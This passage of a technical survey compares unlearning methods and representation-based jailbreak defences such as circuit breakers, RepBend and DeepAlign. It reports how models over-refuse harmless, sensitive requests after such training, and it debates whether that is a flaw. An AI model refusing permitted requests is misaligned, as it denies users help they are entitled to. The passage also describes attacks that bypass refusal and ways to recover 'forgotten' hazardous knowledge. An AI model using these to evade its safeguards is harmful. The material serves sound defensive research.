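In September 2026, Kim, Shen and colleagues published a tougher comparison in *TULIP*, testing RMU and LUNAR against their own new method. One of them had also led the work on LUNAR. They argue that both older methods are flawed because each acts at one fixed layer for every question.

Their evidence comes from an experiment with two models. One was trained on all the TOFU authors, and the other, the oracle, was trained without those in the forget set. The oracle predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers correctly, since grammar and context make many of them predictable. When the researchers replaced a single hidden state in the oracle with the corresponding state from the first model, the oracle predicted every token correctly. The state must already have contained the answer, and the oracle's remaining layers only read it out. The earliest layer at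 which the replacement worked varied widely from token to token.

TULIP therefore estimates, for each token of a forgotten answer, the layer at which the answer has formed. It then trains the state at that layer to be at a right angle to w, the vector that the model uses to score that token as its next word:

forget loss = cos²(h, w)

A retain loss holds the states on other material in place. TULIP is a removal method, because it deletes the part of the state that points to the answer and does not specify what should replace it. (Circuit breakers also use a right angle, but to the old hidden state.)

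Kim and colleagues measured forgetting on TOFU with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the oracle. A score near 1 means the test can't distinguish the two. Utility is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on everything else. The TOFU figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B after forgetting 5% of the authors, and the WMDP figures are for Zephyr 7B.

| Method | TOFU: forgetting | TOFU: utility | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU after biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU after cybersecurity |
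|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 64.7 | 58.9 | 42.7 | 58.8 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.94 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 34.9 | 57.8 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.84 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 40.8 | 57.5 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 37.0 | 52.8 | 26.7 | 58.5 |

On TOFU, across three models and three forget-set sizes, LUNAR forgot better than RMU in seven of nine cases but had lower utility in all nine. Its forgetting also varied widely between runs. The score of 0.54 is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41. On PISTOL, both methods forgot poorly by this measure, while TULIP scored at least 0.75 on all three models.

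On WMDP, LUNAR lowered the cybersecurity score by only two points and the biosecurity score by only nine. The multiple-choice format may be partly responsible. The test records whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that would decline to answer in free text can still get full marks. Another likely reason is that the forget set consisted of documents. LUNAR's detector learns to recognise those documents, and a short exam question on the same subject may not trigger it.

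Kim and colleagues probably did not find the best settings for RMU. Li and colleagues used it to get Zephyr's biosecurity score down to 31.2 with an MMLU score of 57.1, both much better than the 45.2 and 51.2 that Kim and colleagues got. LUNAR may not have had the best settings either, and its inventors had not designed it for whole fields of knowledge. Even so, a random target did better than a meaningful one on the broad subject, and a method with no target did better than either.

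### Whether declining reveals what the model forgot

A recognisable "cannot answer" state could expose the subject that the developer wanted to hide. If a hospital's assistant answers questions about every patient but says that it has no information on one patient's psychiatric treatment, an observer can infer that there was something to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) showed that, with DPO, NPO and LUNAR, an outsider who sees only a model's answers can use its unusual refusals to work out what it has forgotten.

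Shen and colleagues' earlier paper offers a partial reply. They asked the original Llama-2, which had never seen the contracts, about the one LUNAR had removed. Its response, much like the LUNAR model's, was that it didn't have access to specific information about that contract. If a model would respond this way about any contract it has never seen, the response doesn't reveal that the model once had the information.

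But Kim and colleagues' oracle, which had trained on questions about other invented authors, made up a name when asked to name an author absent from its training data. TULIP led the model to give the same made-up name, while LUNAR's model responded that the name was not provided. Kim and colleagues argue that refusing departs from the goal of unlearning, which is for the model to behave as if it had never seen the data. By that standard, the right behaviour depends on what else the model has learned, since a refusal is conspicuous unless the model also declines similar questions.

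An invented answer hides the missing knowledge better than a refusal does, but it is false. A false answer may be tolerable when the question is about a fictional geologist's name, but it is dangerous when the question is about a drug dose. RMU doesn't hide the gap, since gibberish on one subject is at least as noticeable as a polite refusal. Revealing that knowledge was removed matters much more for privacy than for weapons, because a company that removes hazardous virology from a model has little reason to hide it and may well announce it.

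### Deleted or only blocked

RMU changes only three layers and LUNAR one matrix, so the facts may remain elsewhere in the network with no clear path to the output. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", but their own test gave evidence against this. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of the unlearned models, and the probes picked the right WMDP answer only slightly more often than chance. However, these probes could detect only information that the hidden states encoded linearly, and a large fixed vector might keep the later layers from retrieving a fact that their weights still hold.

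Later evidence suggests that RMU blocks access to knowledge rather than erasing it. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, interpreted RMU as adding a large junk vector to the model's activations whenever the context is hazardous. They recovered much of the knowledge by removing that vector's direction.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biosecurity questions and the RMU version 28.1%. After further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RMU version scored 69.5%. A model can't learn virology from mathematics problems, so the RMU version must have kept most of what it needed to choose the right answers. Its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2% during this training, so a general improvement can't explain the gain.

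The recovered scores overstate how much competence the models regained. The project also restored answers by removing a direction, as Arditi and Chughtai had done, and examined the explanations the models gave for them. Only 40 to 47% of these explanations supported the option the model had chosen. Among answers that had been right all along, the share was still only 60 to 63%, so much of the incoherence came from the unlearning rather than the recovery. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern. RMU also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests than the original did, a side effect that neither WMDP nor MMLU measures.

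Another of the six versions, IDK-AP, had learned to say "I don't know". It regained only 5 points after the mathematics training. It may have lost more of the knowledge, but its MMLU score was already 15 points below the RMU version's before that training, so general damage would explain the result equally well.

Shen and colleagues tried several ways of recovering a contract that LUNAR had made a model forget, including rewording the questions and storing the weights in four bits. The model's answers never contained more than about 18% of the correct words. But *Red teaming LLM unlearning* reports that a version of Llama-2 7B made to forget a PISTOL contract with LUNAR still contained most of the answers. The formula for the edit would suggest this, since it adds a shift to the model's states and doesn't change the stored facts.

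TULIP has not passed this test yet. It changes all the layers up to the point where an answer forms, which might reach more of the stored knowledge. Its forgetting score fell only from 0.89 to 0.81 when the questions were reworded, but it fell to 0.30 with four-bit weights. Kim and colleagues did not check whether further training brings the answers back.

How much blocking matters depends on who has the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models on their own servers and can apply it after any further training, just before release. Their customers can't retrain the edited layers or remove a direction from them. Anyone who downloads an open model can do both, and Li and colleagues say their work does not address relearning in that case.

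## Circuit breakers: making harmful states orthogonal to what they were

RMU makes a model unable to write about one subject by training its hidden states toward a random vector. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on RMU, extended the idea to harmful answers of every kind in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method, Representation Rerouting, drops the random vector and only trains harmful states to be at a right angle to what they were before.

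Zou and colleagues started from a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to enter a refusal state when it reads a harmful request but leaves the states that produce harmful text intact. If someone gets the model past the refusal, nothing stops it from finishing the answer. They wanted to interrupt the model while it writes a harmful answer. The model produces a new hidden state at every token, so a safeguard that acts on these states has many chances to work. They also argued that the states behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that led to it, so the defence would need no examples of attacks.

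### Two sets of text and a frozen copy

Training uses two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers, and they discarded any that closely resembled the requests in their later tests. The retain set has ordinary conversations and prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal. For Llama-3, which already refuses many requests, they also added refusals of harmful requests so that the model would keep refusing them after training.

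Llama-3 needed a second adjustment. Its refusal mechanism may be active whenever the prompt contains a harmful request, so the states recorded on a harmful answer might differ from the model's states when someone has bypassed refusal. The researchers therefore added examples that contained only the harmful answer, without the request.

They then keep the original model frozen and train a second version that starts out identical to it. The second version has small extra matrices, called LoRA adapters, in its first 21 layers, and training changes only these. Each training step works as follows:

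1. Draw a batch of texts from each set.
2. Run both versions on the harmful texts and compare their states at layers 10 and 20: rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new)).
3. Run both versions on the retain texts: retain loss = |h_new − h_old|.
4. Adjust the adapters to reduce c_s · (rerouting loss) + c_r · (retain loss).

Here h_old is the frozen model's state for a token and h_new is the trained version's state for the same token. The two weights change during training:

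c_s = α(1 − t/2T), c_r = αt/2T

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. For Llama-3, α is 10 and T is 150, so the weight on rerouting falls from 10 to 5 while the weight on retention rises from 0 to 5. Training first breaks the harmful states with almost no penalty for damaging ordinary ones, and then puts more and more effort into keeping the ordinary ones as they were. The whole process takes 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards the frozen copy is no longer needed, and the new model runs at normal speed.

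The rerouting loss applies to the tokens of the harmful requests as well as the answers. In Rumbelow's experiment, moving request states to the benign average made models comply. Rerouting doesn't move states toward a benign target, so it can disable the model before the answer begins without making the request look benign. But for Llama-3 the two losses partly conflict, because harmful requests appear in both sets, followed by a harmful answer in one and a refusal in the other.

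### A right angle in two dimensions

The cosine of two states is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(h_old, h_new) = (h_old · h_new) / (|h_old| |h_new|)

The cosine similarity of two states is 1 if they point the same way from zero, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The table shows the loss for several places the harmful state (7,3) from the running example could move to.

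| New state | Cosine with (7,3) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (7,3), unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| (2,1), the benign average | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| (3,3), after translation | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| (0,3), after projection | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| (−3,7) | 0 | 0 |
| (3,−7) | 0 | 0 |
| (−30,70) | 0 | 0 |
| (−7,−3), the exact opposite | −1 | 0 |

Without ReLU, training would move the new state past a right angle toward the exact opposite of the old state. That would amount to choosing a target that still lies on the harmful state's axis. With ReLU, the rerouting loss is zero at a right angle or beyond, so it no longer changes the state.

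This leaves many places where a harmful state can end up. In two dimensions, the states at a right angle to (7,3) form a single line. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the states at a right angle to it fill a 4,095-dimensional space, and the loss treats them all alike. It also ignores length, so (−3,7) and (−30,70) score the same. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) points out that the loss also doesn't gather the harmful states into one cluster or separate them from benign ones.

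The second row of the table shows that a harmful state that moved exactly onto the benign average would incur nearly the full loss, because cosine compares directions from zero, and (2,1) and (7,3) lie in almost the same direction. Real models may behave similarly. Marshall and colleagues argued that typical hidden states often lie far from zero. If those states also share a large common component, then a state at a right angle to one of them is far from all of them. In that case the loss would not only fail to specify a benign destination but also drive harmful states out of the region that the later layers can process.

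### Attacks, images and agents

Zou and colleagues tested the method on two open chat models current in mid-2024. They used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, first without disguise and then with nine kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of requests each model fulfilled, with two measures of competence below.

| | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
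|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Automatic rewording (PAIR) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Opening of the answer supplied | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Hidden states steered away from refusal | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |

The third and fourth rows best support the idea behind the method. Both attacks bypass refusal directly, either by making the model start with a compliant sentence or by steering its states much as Arditi and colleagues did. Under these attacks, the original Llama-3 fulfilled most requests, while the version with circuit breakers fulfilled fewer than one in ten. A safeguard that acts on the states behind harmful text can evidently still work when refusal has been bypassed.

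An earlier defence trained Mistral against one particular attack. Attacks on that model still succeeded 31.7% of the time on average, and its MT-Bench score fell to 6.00. Circuit breakers did better on both measures. The new models lost the most competence on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, where each model's score fell by about two points. The average over six benchmarks mostly hides this loss.

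The method also worked on a model that takes images as well as text. Zou and colleagues paired 133 harmful requests with images, and altered the images to make the model comply. The original model fulfilled 91.0% of these requests and the version with circuit breakers 14.3%. Giving the original model a written instruction to avoid harmful answers didn't help, as it then fulfilled 96.2%. Circuit breakers changed scores on two tests of image understanding by at most half a point.

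Agents are models that act by calling software functions, such as one that sends an email. To test them, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions. Llama-3 carried out 58% of these requests, or 82% when the researchers forced it to begin its response with a function call. Circuit breakers lowered these rates to 8% and 14%. The model's score on a test of ordinary function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

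Later tests found that some stronger attacks and multi-turn conversations get past circuit breakers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's states tend to stay in a benign region during such conversations.

The results also don't carry over to every kind of model. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breakers to two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The Llama-based model still fulfilled 52.8% of HarmBench requests, down from 55.4%, and the Qwen-based model 57.9%, down from 60.4%. Lu, Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may arrange their hidden states differently, but they did not test this.

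### Random targets and other variations

Zou and colleagues also tried sending harmful states to random targets and varied the training data. The table gives the average attack success rate over six tests, as a percentage, and the MT-Bench score.

| Version | Llama-3: attacks | Llama-3: MT-Bench | Mistral: attacks | Mistral: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angle to the old state | 2.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
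| One fixed random target, as in RMU | failed to train | – | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| New random target at each step, all coordinates positive | 9.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| New random target at each step, centred on zero | failed to train | – | – | – |
| Right angle, no examples with the request deleted | 5.8 | 8.1 | – | – |
| Right angle, no refusals in the retain set | 0.6 | 7.7 | – | – |

The two kinds of changing target probably behaved differently because their averages differ. Vectors centred on zero point in all directions and cancel out, so training has no consistent direction to follow. Vectors with only positive coordinates, as in RMU, all point roughly the same way, so the target is effectively one fixed direction with some noise. If this is right, Llama-3 could learn to move its harmful states to an arbitrary place, as long as that place didn't change.

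But the fixed target failed in Llama-3 too. Zou and colleagues mention that RMU's loss requires extensive tuning of the target's length, so poor settings may have caused the failure. Training with the fixed target did succeed in Mistral, where it stopped more attacks than the right-angle loss but also lowered the MT-Bench score more, so neither was clearly better there. The main practical advantage of the right-angle loss is that it trained successfully in both models and has no target length to tune.

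The last row of the table shows the same trade-off. Leaving out the refusals made Llama-3 safer by this measure but a worse assistant.

### Training on one kind of harm

If circuit breakers detected harm in general, training on one kind of harm should protect against the others. Zou and colleagues tested this by dividing their harmful texts into six categories, training a separate Llama-3 model on each, and attacking each model with requests from all six.

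Attacks from a model's own training category succeeded between 0 and 8.2% of the time. Protection in other categories varied widely. The model trained only on cybercrime still fulfilled 80.1% of misinformation requests, and the one trained only on chemical and biological harm fulfilled 73.3% of them. The model trained on the broadest category, general harmful behaviour, did much better. Its worst result was fulfilling 20.6% of chemical and biological requests. Without the original model's scores for each category, we can't tell how much protection the narrow models gained outside their own categories.

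Mistral generalised better. After training on cybercrime alone, it fulfilled only 9.4% of the misinformation requests. The highest rate for any pair of training and test categories was 41.4%, for requests about illegal activities after training on chemical and biological harm.

The defence needs examples of the harms, though it may not need examples of attacks. If developers leave a category of harm out of the circuit breaker set, they are relying on the model to generalise to it, which Llama-3 often didn't do.

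### What happens to the states

Zou and colleagues gave the opening words of a harmful answer to Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers, and compared the two versions' internal states token by token. The states remained similar at layer 5, which is below the layers where the loss applies. From layer 10 on, their cosine similarity dropped steeply while the model was still processing the supplied words. In one test on Mistral, the researchers disguised a drug's name by spelling it with hyphens, and the breaker took effect only after the model had begun generating its answer.

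The states also grew much longer, although no term in the loss requires this. One possible reason is that the quickest way to reduce a cosine is to move at a right angle to the current state, which by Pythagoras always lengthens it. For example, moving (3,4), which has length 5, by (4,−3) gives (7,1), which has length about 7.1. Training adjusts the weights, not the states directly, so this is at most part of the explanation.

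RMU deliberately made states long to disrupt the later layers. Circuit breakers also produce long states, whatever the cause, but without setting a target length. The disruption may therefore come as much from the length of the new states as from their being at a right angle to the original ones.

### Detecting harm without changing the states

A simpler defence is to monitor the hidden states and stop the model when they look harmful. Zou and colleagues built such a monitor from the same training data. A probe checks the state at every token of the answer, and if it flags even one, the system replaces the answer with a refusal message. They tried a linear probe and a small neural network, and set each one's threshold so that it wrongly stopped about as many ordinary requests as circuit breakers did. The table gives the average attack success rate over five tests, in per cent.

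| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 80.6 |
| Linear probe | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| Small neural network as probe | 6.8 | 14.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.1 | 11.2 |

The neural probe achieved 87% of the circuit breakers' reduction in Llama-3 and 96% in Mistral. Recognising harmful states without changing them could therefore account for most of the benefit in these tests. But the attackers did not know about the probe or try to evade it, so the probe's true disadvantage is probably larger.

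A probe suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it leaves the model's states intact and produces a readable refusal. Circuit breakers are better suited to open models. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out a probe, but circuit breakers are part of the weights and take more work to remove.

### The cost in harmless requests

MT-Bench and MMLU contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they barely test for over-refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore measured it on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%. XSTest would have been a poor choice because its prompts were in the retain set.

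An outside test gave a much worse result. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, published days after the model's release, used a sample of OR-Bench's roughly 80,000 prompts. These are benign but sensitive prompts that models tend to refuse, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page. Llama-3 refused 4% of the sample, and the version with circuit breakers refused 38.5%.

The two results are compatible, because most chatbot users don't ask about anything sensitive. If circuit breakers affect only requests near the boundary, and raise refusals there by the 34.5 points seen on OR-Bench, then the four-point rise on WildChat would mean that roughly one in nine of its requests were that close to the boundary. A typical user would rarely notice the extra refusals, but someone who regularly asks about medicines, crime or security would often run into them.

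The discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the model refused to respond to a remark about a neighbour who deals drugs and likes guns, while the original Llama-3 replied with sympathy. It also refused to help a person with Covid who could hardly breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". One of the researchers took this as a sign that the model had started reacting to single words. Another participant argued that it was doing more than matching words, because it also rejected harmful requests in French and a euphemistic one about putting a boss to sleep forever.

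A third participant questioned whether refusing suspicious-sounding requests is a flaw. Many OR-Bench prompts are odd, and few people would ask how to install ordinary software while promising not to break in anywhere. The reply was that a developer chooses separately where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests and how hard to make it for an attacker to cross that line. A model that refuses more of everything will resist more attacks, even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé found the same trade-off in the other direction, as reducing over-refusal weakened the defence against disguised requests. Some of the drop from 38.1% to 3.8% may therefore come from refusing more requests overall. A comparison at equal over-refusal on borderline prompts would show how much.

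Lu, Liu and colleagues did their own circuit-breaker training on Llama-3-8B, first with the original kind of data and then with harmful multi-turn conversations added. The first four rows show the percentage of harmless prompts refused in four tests, and the fifth shows the success rate of one multi-turn attack.

| Test | Original model | Circuit breakers | With multi-turn data added |
|---|---|---|---|
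| XSTest | 6.8 | 12.0 | 23.6 |
| OKTest | 9.0 | 16.0 | 27.7 |
| OR-Bench | 8.0 | 14.3 | 36.0 |
| PHTest | 13.7 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| Multi-turn attack success | 58.5 | 36.5 | 16.5 |
| MMLU | 68.3 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K | 79.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

With the original kind of data, over-refusal nearly doubled in all four tests, a smaller rise than in the released model. Extending the defence to conversations roughly doubled over-refusal again. Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed.

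The retain set is part of the problem. When the researchers added harmless but sensitive questions with helpful answers to it, refusals on OR-Bench fell from 36.0% to 11.7%, and the attack succeeded no more often than before. Refusals on XSTest fell less, from 23.6% to 14.0%. The researchers attribute a similar gap in another model to the new examples coming from the same collection as OR-Bench, whereas people wrote the XSTest prompts by hand. An extra loss term that pushes refusal states away from those of borderline harmless questions lowered the rates further, to 8.0% on OR-Bench and 8.4% on XSTest. Severe over-refusal is therefore avoidable with the right-angle loss, but the loss itself doesn't prevent it because it has no term for benign states.

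### Is garbled output a fault?

When a circuit breaker acts, the model may stop making sense. Bullwinkel and colleagues print answers from the released Llama-3 with circuit breakers to five plainly harmful requests. Four are ordinary polite refusals. The fifth, to a request for a blog post promoting self-harm, begins with a few broken phrases, repeats "extremely" several times, and then repeats one character code over and over.

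This mixture follows from the training data. The retain set contains refusals, so the model can still refuse when it recognises a request as harmful. If it starts a harmful answer anyway, its internal states are the rerouted ones, which the later layers never learned to turn into sentences. Lu, Liu and colleagues believe that most harmful states end up near the refusal states, because the retain loss preserves the refusal states while the rerouting loss pushes the harmful ones away from where they were. Training would then be replacing harmful states with refusal states by accident, though the garbled answers suggest that this doesn't always happen.

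Zou and colleagues wanted the new state to be as unhelpful as possible for producing harm. Gibberish succeeds by that standard because it contains no usable instructions. It may also be harder to get around than a refusal. After a refusal, the model can still write "but" and give a harmful answer, which it can't do if it can no longer form sentences.

Circuit breakers cause problems when they trigger on innocent users. A refusal at least tells the user what has happened, so they can rephrase the question, but gibberish looks like a malfunction. This could be especially bad in the self-harm example, since people who write about self-harm may be in distress themselves. Under activation capping, by contrast, a model could still suggest that such a user contact other people. If the model is acting as an agent, a breakdown halfway through a task could also leave the task half finished.

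Gibberish also makes over-refusal harder to measure, because a search for refusal phrases misses it. When Zou and colleagues counted refusals on WildChat, they also used perplexity to find broken answers.

They propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A probe could easily detect the jump in the hidden states when the breaker acts, then stop the model and show a message that the request is considered harmful. Gibberish would then be a sensible internal signal, since users would never see it. Without the probe, it is a fault in any product that sometimes misjudges harmless requests, as this model does. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a fault and adds a loss term to make the model refuse consistently.

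The opening diagram in Zou and colleagues' paper shows a model that begins a harmful answer and then produces only end-of-text markers, which would end the answer. The loss they tested contains nothing that would cause this. They briefly note that harmful states could instead be mapped to "more semantically meaningful directions", such as a refusal direction or the state for the end-of-text marker, but they leave this to future work.

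## Retraining harmful states toward a chosen target: RepBend, triplet loss and DeepAlign

Circuit breakers push a harmful state away from its old position but don't specify where it should go, so the model may refuse or produce gibberish. Three methods from 2025 specify the destination more closely. RepBend makes harmful states resemble one another, the triplet method pulls them toward a shared point, and DeepAlign uses a harmless version of each request to determine where the harmful answer's states should go. All three change the weights, so the retrained model runs at normal speed.

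### RepBend: making harmful states alike

RepBend, the method of Yousefpour and colleagues, trains a copy of the model with a loss that has four terms:

loss = ½|h_new − h_old| on safe text − α|h_new − h_old| on harmful answers − β · (average cosine between the new states on harmful requests) + γ · KL

The first term is a retain loss, the second rewards distance from the old harmful state, and the third makes the states on different harmful requests point the same way. The KL term measures how far the model's next-word probabilities on safe text have drifted from the original model's.

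The third term is meant to produce consistent refusals, although refusal isn't part of its formula. It probably works through the training data, in which some of the harmful requests are answered with refusals. The first term holds the states of those refusals in place, so the easiest way for the states of harmful answers to become similar to them is to move toward them. When Yousefpour and colleagues left the third term out, the model became much less safe. The term's weight hardly mattered once it was above a small value.

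The second term makes training unstable because it has no lower limit. With α at 0.5, moving a harmful state 100 units away lowers the loss by 50, and moving it 1,000 units away lowers it by 500. A circuit breaker's loss reaches zero once the harmful state is at a right angle to the original, but RepBend's keeps pushing the state away for as long as training continues. Yousefpour and colleagues therefore stop after a fixed number of steps, 450 for Llama-3-8B and 300 for Mistral-7B, and they acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to how the terms are weighted.

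Across eight kinds of attack, the retrained Llama-3 fulfilled 3.1% of harmful requests on average, compared with 34.0% for the original model and 8.0% for the released circuit-breaker model. Its average over eight competence tests fell from 67.1 to 65.9. It answered 89.2% of a set of harmless prompts that look like attacks, while the released circuit-breaker model answered 52.4%. But when Yousefpour and colleagues trained circuit breakers themselves, on their own data, that model also answered 89.2%, so the gap came from the training data or settings, not from the loss.

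In their tests, Llama-3 produced garbled text in answers to only 3 of 320 HarmBench requests. They suggest it is more common in Mistral, which was less safe to begin with, and under attacks that use the model's internals. When they forced the retrained Llama-3 to begin a harmful answer, it drifted into random tokens.

RepBend can also produce gibberish in answers to harmless questions, where it does more damage. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Samuel Simko and colleagues independently tested the released RepBend version of Llama-3 on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 49%, compared with 75% for the original model. In one answer, it set up the sum correctly and then repeated a meaningless fragment. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported a fall of only 1.5 points on the same benchmark. The two groups used different testing software,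 and a different prompt format might be enough to trigger the fault. The RepBend version of Mistral showed no such loss.

### The triplet loss: a shared point and a margin

Simko and colleagues replaced RepBend's unlimited push with a loss from face recognition. A triplet loss compares two distances. It trains an item to be closer to one reference point than to another, by at least a set margin. For a harmful state, the loss is

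ReLU(d(h_new, c) − d(h_new, h_old) + m)

where c is the average of the new harmful states in the current batch of training texts, d is a distance that combines length and angle, and m is the margin. The loss is zero once the state is closer to c than to its old position by at least m.

Suppose the old state is at (7,3), the average new harmful state is at (1,11) and the margin is 8, with distances measured in a straight line. The two points are 10 units apart. A new state halfway between them, at (4,7), is 5 units from each, so the loss is 5 − 5 + 8 = 8. If the state reaches (1,11), the loss is 0 − 10 + 8 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero, so training stops moving the state. Because of the margin, the developer no longer has to stop training before the states move too far away.

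Simko and colleagues show that the two older methods are special cases of this loss. Circuit breakers have no shared point and a margin of 1 in cosine distance, while RepBend has a shared point and, in effect, an infinite margin.

The shared point is not a benign state. It is wherever the harmful states happen to gather, and it moves during training. A second triplet term even pushes benign states away from it:

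ReLU(d(b_new, b_old) − d(b_new, c) + m_b)

Here b is a benign state. This keeps benign states near their old positions and far from the harmful cluster. As in RepBend, a KL term also helps preserve the model's ordinary output. The loss does not turn the shared point into a refusal, so by the definitions used here that point is more like an arbitrary target than a safe one.

Simko and colleagues also trained a version on harder examples. Like Zou and colleagues, they wanted the training states to resemble those that follow a successful attack. They inserted a small network at a random layer, trained it to make the model give harmful answers, and used the resulting states for 30% of the harmful training examples.

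The main test was an embedding attack, which changes the numerical vectors that represent the words of a prompt and requires access to the model's weights. Simko and colleagues attacked each of 41 harmful requests in six ways and kept the most harmful answer for each. In the table, StrongREJECT and HarmBench are automatic judges of whether an answer is harmful, and all figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.

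| Version | Attacks: StrongREJECT | Attacks: HarmBench | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2 | 100 | 75.4 | 63.7 | 46.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 29.3 | 90.2 | 75.4 | 63.6 | 48.2 |
| RepBend | 39.0 | 73.2 | 49.1 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Triplet | 12.2 | 65.9 | 74.3 | 63.9 | 45.7 |
| Triplet, harder examples | 4.9 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 63.4 | 44.6 |

The headline drop in attack success rate, from 29% with circuit breakers to 5% with the strongest triplet version, is a difference between 12 successful attacks and 2. Under the HarmBench judge, the drop is much smaller, from 90% to 76%. Simko and colleagues attribute the gap between judges to answers that begin compliantly and then turn into nonsense, which the HarmBench judge tends to count as harmful. If so, the triplet models often still start harmful answers but rarely finish a usable one.

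Both triplet versions kept their scores on benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and written answers, none of which measures over-refusal. The defence also worked less well in Mistral, where embedding attacks succeeded 34% of the time, as scored by StrongREJECT, compared with 41% against circuit breakers.

Simko and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the loss removed, which helps show whether the shared point matters. With neither the pull toward that point nor the push that keeps benign states away from it, 9 of the 41 attacks succeeded. With only the pull, 3 succeeded, and with both, 5 did. A shared point therefore seems to help even if it has no prior meaning for the model, though these counts are small.

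The shared point also came with better coverage of unfamiliar formats. Simko and colleagues translated harmful text or capitalised its letters at random, then measured how far each method moved the model's states compared with the unaltered text. They took the worst case for each request and averaged the results. The full triplet loss moved the states at least 80% as far as it did for the unaltered text, compared with 70% for RepBend and 63% for circuit breakers.

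### DeepAlign: rewriting the request

DeepAlign has the most definite target of the three methods. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Align in Depth* after measuring how well chat models predict harmful answers. Llama-3's chat model assigned a low probability to the first token of a harmful answer. From the second token to the eighth, it predicted the answer about as well as the base model, which had no safety training. Ordinary refusal training therefore seems to act mainly on the first few words, so DeepAlign trains the model to turn away from a harmful answer after it has begun.

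The training data comes from the harmful requests and answers that Zou and colleagues used for circuit breakers. Zhang and colleagues extended each pair in three steps:

1. A chat model rewrites the harmful request as a harmless one, keeping as much of the wording and sentence structure as possible.
2. The model they want to protect answers the rewritten request.
3. WildGuard, a model that detects harmful text, checks the rewritten request and its answer, and the researchers discard the example if it flags either.

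For example, a user might ask for a note that frightens a flatmate into paying the user's rent. The harmful answer could begin, "Pay up tonight or you will regret it." A rewritten request might ask for a note that reminds a flatmate to pay their own share, and the model might answer, "Hi Sam, could you send your share of the rent by Friday?"

Training then combines the two. The model reads the harmful request, followed by "Pay up tonight or" and then the polite reminder with its opening "Hi" deliberately removed: "Sam, could you send your share of the rent by Friday?" Training steers the state at "or" using the original model's state at "Hi", so that "Sam" becomes a natural next word. The model learns to stop partway through a threat and continue with a polite reminder.

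### A matched direction

The loss compares three states. Let h_harm be the original model's state on the combined text, h_safe its state on the harmless request and answer, and h_new the retrained model's state on the combined text. Then

detoxify loss = −α · cos(h_new, h_safe − h_harm) − β · cos(h_new, h_safe − h_harm)

The α part covers the last few tokens before the switch, and the β part covers the tokens after it. A retain loss, −cos(h_new, h_old), keeps the states on the harmless request's answer pointing in the same direction as before. Training changes layers 21 to 30 of the model's 32, and the loss applies to the output of the last layer.

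After the switch, the pairs match as closely as possible. Both h_safe and h_harm might belong to the word "rent" in the same sentence, differing only because of the text before it. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of the topic and wording and leaves the influence of the harmful context. Before the switch, the match is looser, since the state at "or" is paired with the state at "Hi". Zhang and colleagues steer only the last few tokens in this part because the model still has to recognise the earlier ones as harmful.

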